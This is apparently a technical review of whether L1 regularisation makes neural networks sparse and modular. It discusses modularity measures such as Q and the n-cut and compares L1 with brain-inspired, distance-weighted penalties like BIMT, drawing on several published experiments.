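If the researchers test L1 only at λ = 0.001, the new method seems to halve the number of connections for almost the same loss. If they test L1 only at λ = 0.1, the new method seems to cut the loss by three quarters. But at λ = 0.01, L1 has the same loss as the new method and a third fewer connections. A fair comparison requires testing both methods over a range of λ, then comparing sparsity at equal loss or loss at equal sparsity. Wong and colleagues tried 100 values, from the smallest that removed every weight down to a thousandth of that, and kept the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best.

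Choosing λ only for the lowest error can make L1 look less sparse than it could be, because the λ that predicts best tends to keep irrelevant inputs. Allerbo describes choosing λ by error on held-out data, so the function with nine inputs may partly reflect this choice. A slightly stronger penalty might have removed several of those inputs with little increase in error.

Using the same λ for L1 and for a penalty that weights each connection by its length isn't a fair comparison, even though L1 is a special case of that penalty. In the four-input experiment by Liu, Gan and Tegmark, the layout is 2 units wide and the layers are 0.1 apart, so the average connection is about 0.77 units long. Reducing the width to zero gives plain L1, but every connection is then only 0.1 long. With λ unchanged, the average penalty would be about an eighth as strong.

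The number of connections depends on what counts as zero. Martius and Lampert used a cutoff of 0.001, and Ziyin and Wang suggest the same value for neural networks but 0.000001 for linear models. *Memory Bounded Deep Convolutional Networks* warns that tiny weights can matter, because later layers can magnify their effect. For example, weights of 0.0005 and 200 in successive layers multiply to 0.1. Researchers should therefore state the cutoff, set the weights below it to zero and measure the loss again.

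Researchers comparing L1 with another method should retrain the remaining weights without a penalty either for both methods or for neither. Otherwise, L1 may have a higher loss only because its penalty shrinks the weights.

L1's results also depend on the optimiser. Ziyin and Wang note that deep learning researchers have usually just added L1 to the loss and run gradient descent. A comparison with this version may reflect the optimiser more than the penalty. Better solvers can also make it practical to try many values of λ. On CIFAR-10 features, Wong and colleagues' solver took 33 minutes for 100 values, while an earlier experiment with a standard deep learning library took about four hours for one.

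Results also vary with the random starting weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that an unlucky start could leave a KAN larger than necessary. For the formula xy/2 + z/2, L0.5 succeeded in one run out of 20 and the L0 gates in 19, but a paper that showed only the best run of each would make them look equally good. Researchers should run both methods the same number of times and report how much the results vary.

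Finally, the methods should be compared on a measure that neither optimises directly, such as how well one part of the network performs its task when the rest is switched off. A network trained to have short connections will do well on total connection length, and one trained with an entropy term will do well on entropy. Drawings of the networks can be biased in the same way. The L1 penalty does not depend on the order of neurons within a layer, so a network made of two separate parts can look tangled until someone reorders its neurons.

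## Sparse and modular are different properties

Whether a sparse network is modular depends on how its remaining weights are arranged. Researchers use "modular" in three senses. In a structurally modular network, neurons form groups with more or stronger connections within groups than between them. In a spatially modular network, neurons with similar functions lie near each other in an assigned layout. In a functionally modular network, different parts serve different tasks. A network can have one of these properties without the others, and L1 affects each differently.

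### Measuring groups of connections

The usual measure of structural modularity is a number called Q. Newman (2006), in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why it isn't enough to count the connections between groups: putting every neuron into one group leaves none to count. Q compares the connections inside groups with the number that chance would put there:

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m).

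The sum runs over all pairs of neurons i and j in the same group. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the two neurons are connected and 0 if they aren't, kᵢ is the number of connections neuron i has, and m is the number of connections in the network. For weighted connections, |w| replaces the 1s. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) gives an equivalent form that is easier to work out by hand. It is the sum, over all groups, of the fraction of all connections that lie inside the group minus the square of the group's share of all connection ends.

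The following two weight matrices each connect four neurons to four others through eight weights of 1.

| | Two blocks | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |
| Row 4 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 |

L0 and L1 are 8 for both matrices. The first consists of two separate parts with four neurons each. All eight connections lie inside a part, and each part has half of the connection ends, so Q = 1 − (¼ + ¼) = 0.5. This is the highest value possible with two groups, since the limit for k groups is 1 − 1/k. In the second matrix, the connections form a single loop through all eight neurons, and any division into two groups has to cut the loop at least twice. The best division leaves six connections inside the groups, so Q = 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. (Dividing the ring into three groups gives a slightly higher value, 0.28.)

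Another measure is the normalised cut, or n-cut. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) applied it to trained networks. For each group, the n-cut divides the weight of the connections that leave the group by the weight of all connections attached to its neurons, then adds up these fractions. A lower n-cut means a more modular network. The blocks have an n-cut of 0 and the ring has 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of connection weight that crosses between groups, which is a quarter for the ring.

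Large networks have far too many possible groupings to try them all, so researchers use eigenvalues of a matrix built from the connections. One of these eigenvalues measures how easily the network divides in two. Give each neuron a number x, with the numbers balanced around zero, so that connected neurons have numbers as similar as possible. The eigenvalue is the lowest achievable value of

Σ |wᵢⱼ|(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σ kᵢxᵢ²,

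where the upper sum runs over the connections and the lower one over the neurons. In the block matrix, every neuron in one part can have the number 1 and every neuron in the other −1. No connection joins different numbers, so the eigenvalue is 0. In the ring, the numbers have to change somewhere along the loop, and the lowest value is 0.29.

This eigenvalue changes smoothly with the weights, so it can be used as a penalty that encourages modularity directly. Filan and colleagues penalised it and the next two eigenvalues in small networks trained to classify handwritten digits. After pruning, the average n-cut for 12 groups was 7.1 without the penalty and 5.5 with it, while accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

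### Why sparse networks score well by chance

Removing connections can raise Q even if the remaining ones follow no plan. Deleting every other connection in the ring leaves four separate pairs of neurons and raises Q from 0.28 to 0.75. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* reports that random networks can have a Q as high as networks built with modules. McDiarmid and Skerman report that if each node of a large random network has d connections on average, the best Q is of the order of 1/√d, so it is close to zero in dense networks and substantial in sparse ones.

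A high Q after L1 training may therefore reflect only the number of connections that L1 removed. A fairer test is to shuffle the weights within each layer, which keeps the number of zeros and the sizes of the weights the same, and then compare the Q of the shuffled network's best grouping with that of the original's. Comparing a network's best grouping with random groupings of the same network would be misleading, because McDiarmid and Skerman show that random groupings have a Q below zero on average, so almost any network would pass.

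Maximising Q can also merge small modules. If part of the network has no connections to the rest and contains fewer than √(2m) connections, the grouping with the highest Q never divides it. In a network with a million connections, this limit is about 1,400, so two modules of 600 connections each, joined to each other by a single connection and to nothing else, would count as one.

### Measuring layout and function

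Measuring spatial modularity requires a layout and a way to tell which neurons have similar functions. Suppose eight neurons stand in a row, one unit apart, four working on task A and four on task B. In the order AAAABBBB, two neurons with the same task are on average 1.67 units apart. In the order ABABABAB, the average is 3.33, slightly more than the 3 units expected from a random order. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) placed neurons on a square grid and used a related measure, the fraction of isolated neurons. A neuron is isolated if none of its eight neighbours belongs to the same functional group. As with structural modularity, the paper compared each trained network with random rearrangements of its neurons.

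Researchers usually test functional modularity by removing part of a network and measuring what stops working. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, turn this into a score for a network with two parts and two tasks. In a simplified version, the effect of removing a part is 0 if a task is unharmed and 1 if performance falls to chance. For each part, the effect on task B is subtracted from the effect on task A. If removing the first part has an effect of 0.8 on A and 0.1 on B, the result is 0.7. If removing the second part has effects of 0.2 and 0.7, the result is −0.5. The score is half the difference between these two results, here 0.6. It would be 1 if each part were essential to a different task and irrelevant to the other.

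In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) look for sets of weights rather than groups of neurons, because two tasks can use the same neuron through different connections. They freeze a trained network and learn which weights it can do without on one task. In one experiment, a network had learned to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. When they deleted the weights needed for the first pair, accuracy on that pair fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%.

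A network's neurons can form densely connected groups without each group specialising in a different part of the task. Béna and Goodman built networks from two such groups of 25 neurons, each of which received an image of one digit. To solve the task, the groups only had to exchange one bit in each direction, indicating whether the digit was odd or even. With about 11% of the possible connections between the groups, the modularity score Q was 0.4, close to its maximum of 0.5, but the groups were only weakly specialised. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. At 11%, there are still about 70 connections in each direction, which can carry much more than one bit.

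Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, found a similar gap. They trained networks to maximise the share of squared weight inside preassigned groups. This share is 1 for the block matrix and 0.75 for the ring. The resulting groups were no more specialised by task than groups in ordinary networks.

### Why L1 does not aim at modules

The argument against expecting L1 to produce modules has three premises: the penalty doesn't depend on where a weight leads, it doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, and it favours neurons that serve several outputs. These premises are not all evidence against the same kind of modularity.

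The blocks and the ring illustrate the first premise, because both matrices have the same L1 penalty although only one separates into two parts. But the matrices also compute different functions, and the training loss will usually be lower for one of them. The equal penalties therefore don't show that training with L1 will fail to find modules in a task that has them.

Spatial modularity depends on the order of the neurons. In a fully connected network, neurons in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the network's output or its L1 penalty. Only one in 35 orderings of four A neurons and four B neurons keeps each group together, and L1 doesn't favour those orderings. *Growing Brains* uses this permutation symmetry to explain why ordinary training doesn't produce spatial modules, and Liu, Khona and colleagues found that L1 networks were laid out no better than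 random rearrangements.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark conjecture that permutation symmetry is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. The symmetry can't fully explain the difference in structural modularity, because Q and the n-cut do not depend on the order of the neurons. Swapping the second and third columns of the block matrix changes its rows to 1 0 1 0 and 0 1 0 1, and the lines in a drawing of the network now cross. Q is still 0.5, because the same neurons are connected.

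L1 can favour sharing neurons between outputs, which makes a network less functionally modular. Suppose two outputs both need the same input signal at full strength. Two separate neurons can supply it, each with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, for a total L1 penalty of 4. A single neuron can also feed both outputs, and its L1 penalty is lowest with an incoming weight of √2 and two outgoing weights of 1/√2, for a total of 2√2, or about 2.83. The shared network is less modular because removing its neuron disables both outputs, while removing one of the separate neurons disables only one. L2 also favours sharing here, with the same minimum penalties of 4 and 2.83.

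Sharing weights can make a network easier to interpret, since a researcher then has one computation to explain instead of two. But training may not find a way to share weights, even when sharing would lower the penalty. In the addition experiment, the network received one pair of numbers at a time, so it could have used the same weights for both sums, but it learned largely separate ones. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sending different inputs through the same part of a network is hard to learn. When they trained networks to add and multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between. Sharing seemed to depend more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. These experiments were not designed to test L1, which might make sharing more common.

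### When L1 favours separate parts

The best objection to this argument comes from tasks that have nothing in common. Suppose a network has to copy x₁ to y₁ and x₂ to y₂ through two linear hidden neurons. It can use one neuron for each input, with four weights of 1. Or one neuron can compute a multiple of x₁ + x₂ and the other a multiple of x₁ − x₂, and the outputs can add and subtract these to recover x₁ and x₂. This takes eight weights of about 0.71. The L1 penalty is 4 for the separate neurons and 5.66 for the mixed ones. The L2 penalty is 4 for both, because eight times 0.71² is also 4. L1 therefore favours separate neurons here, and L2 favours neither solution.

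L1 favours separate neurons because it favours a few strong paths over many weak ones. The neurons for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can each be split into two half-strength neurons, one that only links x₁ to y₁ and one that only links x₂ to y₂. This removes the paths from x₁ to y₂ and from x₂ to y₁, but their contributions cancelled out, so the outputs do not change. The L1 penalty also stays at 5.66. Each task now has two half-strength neurons, and replacing each pair with one full-strength neuron lowers the penalty to 4. Under L2, this merging does not change the penalty.

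The same reasoning covers any number of inputs and outputs, if the two tasks share none of them and the neurons are linear. Splitting a mixed neuron in this way never raises the L1 penalty, once the new neurons' incoming and outgoing weights are balanced. The reasoning can fail for ReLU neurons, because splitting one changes what the network computes. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, a ReLU neuron that adds them outputs 0, whereas separate ReLU neurons output 1 and 0. The training loss may therefore prevent the split.

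The L1 penalty also stops favouring complete separation as soon as the tasks overlap. Suppose the outputs are y₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂ and y₂ = 0.5x₁ + x₂. A separate neuron can compute each output. Alternatively, the neuron that computes y₁ can also send half its activation to y₂, while a second neuron adds the missing 0.75x₂. The table gives the lowest penalty for each of these arrangements and for a third, in which the neurons compute the sum and difference of the inputs.

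| Hidden neurons | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| One for each output | 4.90 | 4.47 |
| One shared, one for y₂ only | 4.73 | 4.00 |
| Sum and difference | 5.46 | 4.00 |

L1 still penalises the full mixture most, but it penalises the network with a shared neuron least. Let c be the weight of each output's minor input, which is 0.5 here. The penalty is 4√(1 + c) with separate neurons and 2(1 + c) + 2√(1 − c²) with a shared neuron, which is lower for every c between 0 and 1. The difference is tiny when the overlap is small. With c = 0.1, the penalties are 4.195 and 4.190, so the starting weights could easily matter more than the penalty. L1 clearly supports separate neurons only when the tasks share little or nothing.

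Even when a task splits into independent parts, training with L1 may not find the solution that separates them. Liu, Gan and Tegmark describe the network they trained on the four-input problem with L1 alone as "neither modular nor optimally sparse", even though y₁ and y₂ depend on different inputs, which should suit L1 well.

### Does regularisation cause modularity?

*Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization*, a forum post, takes the opposite view but labels its argument exploratory. It reasons that L1 and L2 penalise parameters, most of which are weights, so they mainly penalise connections. A penalty on connections may also be why brains are modular. The post cites work by Clune and colleagues, in which networks became modular when connections were penalised, and research by Filan and colleagues on trained networks. It then argues that modular networks adapt more easily to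 related problems, which would explain why regularised networks do better on new data.

The comparison with brains is weaker than it looks because the biological evidence the post quotes concerns total wiring length. A penalty on length depends on where a connection leads, which L1 ignores. The post also treats L1 and L2 as one mechanism, although they differ in the copying example. Its case for L1 therefore rests mainly on the trained networks.

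*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of Filan and colleagues' work, describes fully connected image classifiers that had 90% of their weights pruned in the last phase of training. It compares each one with 320 networks made by shuffling its weights within each layer. All ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles, as did seven of the ten trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, only one of ten did, and five had a higher n-cut than all of their shuffles. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised the CIFAR-10 figure from one to nine out of ten.

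These networks were still far from being divided into separate parts. With four groups, about half the connection weight crossed from one group to another, compared with about 60% in untrained networks. The 2020 paper calls them "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Pruning alone does not explain the clustering. Filan and colleagues trained networks on random images with random labels. When there were too many images to memorise, the pruned networks were no more clustered than their shuffles. With only 3,000 images, networks trained without dropout memorised all the labels, and each was more clustered than all of its shuffles. The task also affects clustering. In one test, each image contained two digits side by side. Networks that had to add two different digits, and could process each half separately, were more clustered relative to their shuffles than networks that saw two digits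 of the same kind.

The 2021 paper also tests L1 and L2. The following table gives average n-cuts for networks trained on MNIST, using 12 groups and 50 shuffles per network. All the networks reached about 98% accuracy.

| Training | Before pruning | Shuffled | After pruning | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10.02 | 10.17 | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 8.35 | 9.25 |
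| L1 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 10.06 | 2.72 |
| L2 | 9.64 | 9.39 | 8.34 | 8.60 |

Before pruning, the L1 networks had the lowest n-cut, the result that supports the forum post. But shuffling their weights lowered it much further, so the trained arrangement was less modular than a random one with the same weights. After pruning, the L1 networks had the highest n-cut in the table, with about 84% of the connection weight crossing between groups. The results on Fashion-MNIST were similar. Across all the image experiments, including those with convolutional networks, none of the 25 L1 networks was more clustered than all of its shuffles, before or after pruning.

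The shuffled figures for L1 may exaggerate the difference, because a network can have a low n-cut without having useful modules. With 12 groups, a network made of 11 isolated pairs of neurons and one large connected group has an n-cut of 0. Filan and colleagues found near-zero values of this kind in some networks trained with L2, and retrained those networks. Shuffling a very sparse L1 network probably scatters its few large weights and creates similar fragments. But the high n-cut of the pruned L1 networks doesn't depend on the shuffles, and is hard to reconcile with the claim that L1 causes modularity.

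L1 did better on a different kind of task, when Filan and colleagues trained networks to compute 512 polynomials of two variables, all sums of the same few terms, such as x²y. After pruning, the L1 networks had an average n-cut of 6.67, compared with 8.47 for their shuffles and 8.01 for networks trained without regularisation. Each of the five L1 networks was more clustered than all of its shuffles. But their average test loss was 0.19, eight times that of the unregularised networks, so the comparison does not show that L1 makes networks more modular at the same level of performance.

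## Modules in space: L1 against distance-weighted penalties

A plain L1 penalty treats all connections alike, whichever neurons they join. A distance-weighted penalty gives every neuron a position and penalises long connections more than short ones. The idea comes from biology, where a long nerve fibre takes up more space and uses more energy than a short one. Researchers have usually compared distance-weighted penalties with plain L1, so their experiments also test L1.

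### Evolved networks that pay for their connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested an old conjecture in neuroscience that brains are modular because connections take resources to build and maintain. They simulated the evolution of small networks with eight input pixels, four on the left and four on the right. The networks had to detect whether both halves contained a pattern of interest, so the task divides into a left part and a right part.

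Each run evolved a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. In every generation, the simulation copied the better networks with random changes. Fifty runs selected networks only for correct answers. Another fifty also selected for a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The simulation moved the hidden neurons to the positions that minimised this cost before calculating it. The table compares the two sets of runs.

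| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different groups | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt to a related task | 65 | 3 |

Sparsity alone probably explains part of the rise in Q. Among randomly generated networks, those with a lower connection cost tended to have a higher Q, and penalising that cost also raised Q on a task that does not divide into parts. The second row is better evidence because it shows that the groups often matched the two halves of the task.

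Clune and colleagues found that penalising the number of connections, regardless of length, increased modularity about as much as penalising length did. This is an L0 penalty, which evolution can reduce because it doesn't need a gradient. Every connection had a weight of −2, −1, 1 or 2, so the sum of the absolute weights was between one and two times the number of connections, and an L1 penalty would probably have had a similar effect. However, these networks had at most 106 connections, and evolution searches differently from gradient descent.

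Whether a preference for short connections makes networks modular may depend on the search method. Clune and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Jacobs and Jordan, in which networks that learned with this preference became more modular, and a later study that failed to reproduce the result with other learning algorithms. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues continued the evolutionary work in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) and found that a connection cost also makes networks hierarchical.

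### Positions, lengths and swaps

Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), the method that Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed in *Seeing is Believing*, brings connection costs to gradient descent. It first places the neurons of each layer at equal intervals along a line of width A, with successive lines a distance y\* apart. The length d of a connection is the sideways distance between its two neurons plus y\*. Training then minimises

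training loss + λ Σ d|w|,

with a similar term for the biases.

For their formula experiments, Liu and colleagues set A to 2 and y\* to 0.1. A connection straight to the next layer is then 0.1 long, while one that also crosses half the width is 1.1 long and has eleven times the penalty. In effect, every weight has its own L1 strength, unless A is zero, which gives plain L1. With λ = 0.01, the short connection grows from zero if it reduces the training loss by at least 0.001 per unit of weight, but the long one has to reduce it by 0.011.

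Gradient descent can leave a useful neuron in a bad position. Suppose x₁ and y₁ are at position 0, and x₂ and y₂ are at position 1. The hidden neuron at position 0 copies x₂ to y₂, and the one at position 1 copies x₁ to y₁. All four connections have a weight of 1 and a length of 1.1, so the penalty is 4.4λ. If the two hidden neurons swap places and keep their connections, every length falls to 0.1 and the penalty falls to 0.4λ. Gradient descent is unlikely to find this swap, because gradually exchanging the neurons' roles would raise the total loss at first.

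BIMT therefore makes such swaps directly. Every 200 steps, it ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights. It then swaps each of the top six with the neuron in the same layer that reduces the distance-weighted penalty most, if any swap reduces it. Like any reordering of neurons, a swap changes neither the network's output nor a plain L1 penalty, which is 4λ before and after the swap in the example.

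### What BIMT found

On the original four-input task, where the two outputs depend on separate inputs, BIMT produced two separate networks, one for each output. For a task with outputs x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², one layer had only three active neurons, which corresponded to the three squares. For the distance formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), one layer had a single active neuron, and its activation closely followed the quantity under the square root.

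Liu and colleagues also trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It developed three parallel branches, which they compare to voters in a majority vote. But removing any one branch reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so the branches depend on one another even though they look separate in the drawing. The drawings also vary between runs. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 to the starting weights noticeably changed the later layers, although the tree-like shape remained.

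The published version of the paper compares BIMT against plain L1 and against training without a penalty, averaging over five random starts. All three methods reached 100% accuracy on three tasks, including the addition task. The next table covers the other five tasks.

| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs (loss) | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 |
| Shared squares (loss) | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 |
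| Distance formula (loss) | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 |
| Regression by a small transformer (loss) | 0.000078 | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

BIMT's loss is about seven times as high as L1's on the shared squares and the distance formula, but no higher on the task with separate outputs. Liu and colleagues describe the drop in performance from BIMT as modest, which is accurate in absolute terms.

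### The five-way comparison

To find out which part of BIMT matters, Liu and colleagues trained networks in five ways: with no penalty, with L1, with length-weighted L1, with L1 and swaps, and with full BIMT. The task was

y₁ = x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and y₂ = x₁x₄ − x₂x₃.

Both outputs depend on all four inputs, but only through the products x₁x₄ and x₂x₃. An efficient network can compute each product once, in its own module, and combine them at the end.

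Training with BIMT produced this arrangement. The test loss was somewhat higher than without a penalty but lower than with L1. Length weighting or swaps alone gave "reasonably interpretable" networks, and using both gave the clearest diagram. Liu and colleagues described the L1 network as "neither modular nor optimally sparse" for this task, where the outputs share both products, not for the task with separate outputs, which should suit L1 better.

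The claim about sparsity is based on pruning curves. Liu and colleagues sorted each network's weights and biases by size, set those below a cutoff to zero, and measured the test loss as the cutoff rose. BIMT and length-weighted L1 gave the lowest loss for a given number of remaining parameters, below that of plain L1. The curves vary the cutoff but not the penalty strength λ, so plain L1 might have come closer with a different λ.

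One plausible explanation is that length weighting breaks ties. Suppose two neurons have identical activations, and their connections to a third must have weights that sum to 1. If the connections are 0.1 and 0.6 long, the length-weighted penalty is 0.1λ with all the weight on the nearer neuron, 0.35λ with an even split and 0.6λ with all of it on the farther one. The plain L1 penalty is λ in all three cases. The choice of the nearer neuron is arbitrary, but it leaves one connection instead of two.

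Swaps could also help because they bring strongly connected neurons closer together, which reduces the penalty on the connections that matter most. The adaptive lasso similarly penalises weights less if their first estimates were large. However, L1 with swaps was not among the best methods in the pruning curves, so most of the improvement there came from length weighting.

### Recurrent networks on a grid

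In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues applied BIMT to a recurrent network, whose hidden neurons feed one another and so carry information from one moment to the next. They placed its 400 hidden neurons on a 20 × 20 grid and trained it on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks share components, so a network could use the same group of neurons for several of them.

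The penalty was an ordinary L1 penalty on all weights, plus a second term that multiplied each weight between hidden neurons by the length of its connection. Removing the second term leaves L1 at full strength, so the comparison is cleaner than in the earlier design, where setting A to zero weakens the whole penalty.

After training with BIMT, only about 100 neurons near the middle of the grid were still important. Liu, Khona and colleagues grouped them by how much their activity varied in each task, and found that neurons in the same group lay close together. To test this, they randomly rearranged the important neurons 10,000 times. The BIMT network had a far smaller share of isolated neurons and far more compact groups, on average, than its rearranged versions. Networks trained with L1 or with no penalty were indistinguishable from their own rearranged versions on both measures.

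BIMT also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than L1 on the grid, whether sparsity was measured by the number of active neurons or by total wiring length. Wiring length is a biased measure because BIMT reduces it directly and L1 doesn't. The result for active neurons is stronger evidence because their number doesn't depend on their positions.

In the two other experiments, however, BIMT and L1 traded accuracy for sparsity about equally well. One experiment placed the neurons in a single row instead of a grid, and the other used a harder set of 84 tasks. BIMT networks still had clear spatial groups in both. Length weighting therefore gave the networks a spatial layout without reducing their accuracy or sparsity, but it did not consistently make them sparser.

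### Is a spatial test fair to L1?

An L1 network was bound to fail the spatial test. Because of permutation symmetry, the researchers' placement of its neurons is arbitrary, so comparing the network with 10,000 random rearrangements only compares one arbitrary layout with 10,000 others. We can't conclude from this result whether L1 networks contain groups of neurons that someone could have placed together.

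A fairer test would rearrange the L1 network's neurons after training to make the wiring as short as possible, then check whether neurons with similar functions end up close together. This will happen only if those neurons are also strongly connected to each other or to the same neurons. The rearrangement should use only the connections, because any network would pass if its neurons were sorted by function.

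The version with L1 and swaps in the five-way comparison comes close to this. Since swapping neurons doesn't change the L1 penalty, this version should be roughly the same network as L1 alone, with its neurons in a better order. The match is exact only if the optimiser's running averages move with the neurons. The drawing of this version was "reasonably interpretable", while the drawing of the plain L1 network was not modular. This suggests that the order of the neurons was part of the problem with L1. Full BIMT produced a clearer drawing, which suggests that order was not the whole problem.

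Measures that ignore positions support both conclusions. The pruning curves depend only on parameter sizes and test loss, so rearranging the L1 network would not change its curve. The same is true of Q, which the published version of *Seeing is Believing* reports for all eight tasks.

| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Shared squares | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
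| Distance formula | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Two crescents of points | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Addition with remainder | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Permutations of four objects | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Regression by a small transformer | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

BIMT has the highest Q on every task, so its advantage does not come only from the choice of a spatial test. But L1 alone accounts for 70% to 82% of the increase in Q on the three formulas and the addition task, about half on the permutation task, and little or none on the other three. On the task with separate outputs, where L1 and BIMT have similar losses, their scores differ by only 0.07, and each score has a margin of 0.04.

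Sparse networks can have a high Q by chance, and the comparison does not include shuffled versions of each network to test for this. BIMT also has a much higher loss than L1 on the shared squares and distance formula tasks, so a stronger L1 penalty might have raised Q further at the same loss as BIMT.

### Finding circuits automatically

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) compares the methods by how easily a program can find a circuit in each network. Nainani trained a network on handwritten digits in each of the five ways, then searched for the neurons that detect circles and those that detect straight lines.

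The search uses activation patching. To find the circuit for circles, it runs the network once on an 8 and once on a 3, which looks similar but has no closed loop. It then copies one neuron's activation from the first run into the second and measures how far the output moves towards the output for the 8. The neurons with the largest effect in each layer form the circuit. For straight lines, the digit pairs include 4 and 9.

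The table shows how much each circuit's output differs from the whole network's output, measured on the raw scores (logits) for each digit. A smaller difference is better. The table also shows each circuit's sparsity, where 1 would mean no connections.

| Training | Circles: difference | Circles: sparsity | Lines: difference | Lines: sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 0.864 | 7.12 | 0.864 |
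| L1 | 2.34 | 0.955 | 1.38 | 0.956 |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 0.963 | 1.69 | 0.958 |
| Length-weighted L1 | 1.80 | 0.982 | 1.47 | 0.981 |
| BIMT | 1.27 | 0.986 | 1.33 | 0.984 |

Nainani concludes that BIMT is better on both tasks. The 95% intervals of BIMT and L1 do not overlap for circles, but they overlap almost completely for straight lines, so on that task the two circuits are about equally faithful to their networks. The difference in sparsity is clearer, since the BIMT circuits have roughly a third as many connections as the L1 circuits on both tasks. Most of this reduction comes from length weighting.

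The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they come from 50 samples of 500 images, which capture variation between images but not between training runs. L1 with and without swaps should give roughly equivalent networks, yet their differences are 1.95 and 2.34 for circles, and 1.69 and 1.38 for lines. If training runs vary this much, BIMT's advantage on circles still looks real, but a gap of 0.05 on lines is too small to show a difference.

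The practical benefits were small. The L1 circuit for circles distinguished 3s from 8s with 96.1% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for the BIMT circuit, and finding it took 94.3 seconds, compared with 93.8. Training with swaps needed almost one and a half times as much memory. Nainani also warns that the remaining neurons of a very sparse network might all be polysemantic, in which case a small circuit would not be easy to interpret. The experiment also doesn't establish that the circuits detect circles, because a 3 and an 8 differ in other ways.

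### Spatially embedded recurrent networks

Achterberg and colleagues developed a related method in 2023 to study how physical constraints shape brains. The penalty in their spatially embedded recurrent networks multiplies the size of each weight by the distance between its two neurons, as in BIMT, and also by their communicability. Communicability adds up all the routes between two neurons, including indirect ones, counting longer routes less. A direct connection therefore has a higher penalty if its two neurons are already well connected through other neurons.

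Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, compared these networks with networks trained using plain L1. They placed 100 neurons in a 5 × 5 × 4 box and trained 1,000 networks of each kind, with gradually increasing penalty strengths. Each network had to remember a goal shown in one of four places and, after a delay, choose whichever of two options was closer to it. They also trained 100 networks of each kind to recognise spoken digits, using neurons that send brief pulses as biological neurons do.

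The spatially embedded networks had a higher Q than the L1 networks on both tasks. Q doesn't depend on position, so the objection about spatial tests doesn't apply to this result. But the result doesn't show that distance caused the difference, because communicability could have caused it.

Q also rose during training in the L1 networks, and some of them became quite modular. These modular L1 networks had high entropy, whereas among the spatially embedded networks, the more modular ones had lower entropy. Entropy is low when a few connections hold most of the total weight. Sheeran and colleagues infer that L1 allows many kinds of modular network, while the spatial penalty allows only a few that follow from its constraints. A researcher who knows those constraints can predict roughly where the strong connections will be, but in an L1 network would have to find the modules first.

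Later work addresses two weaknesses of these comparisons. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) lets neurons move during training and divides all distances by their average, which keeps the penalty's overall strength comparable with plain L1. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) makes the layout less arbitrary by giving artificial neurons the positions of real cortical neurons, as an alternative to a regular grid.

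### Modules in navigation networks

Soligo and colleagues applied distance-weighted penalties to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. One task was to reach a goal on a 4 × 4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. Another was the same game in three dimensions, and a third was to move to the correct one of two keys. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each.

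Their penalty is the log penalty, applied to each weight multiplied by its length minus 0.95. Lengths run from 1 for a connection straight to the next layer to about 1.41 for the longest, so the multiplier runs from 0.05 to 0.46. When they subtracted 1 instead, straight connections had no penalty and the networks kept many of them. The groups these connections formed corresponded poorly to groups of neurons with correlated activity.

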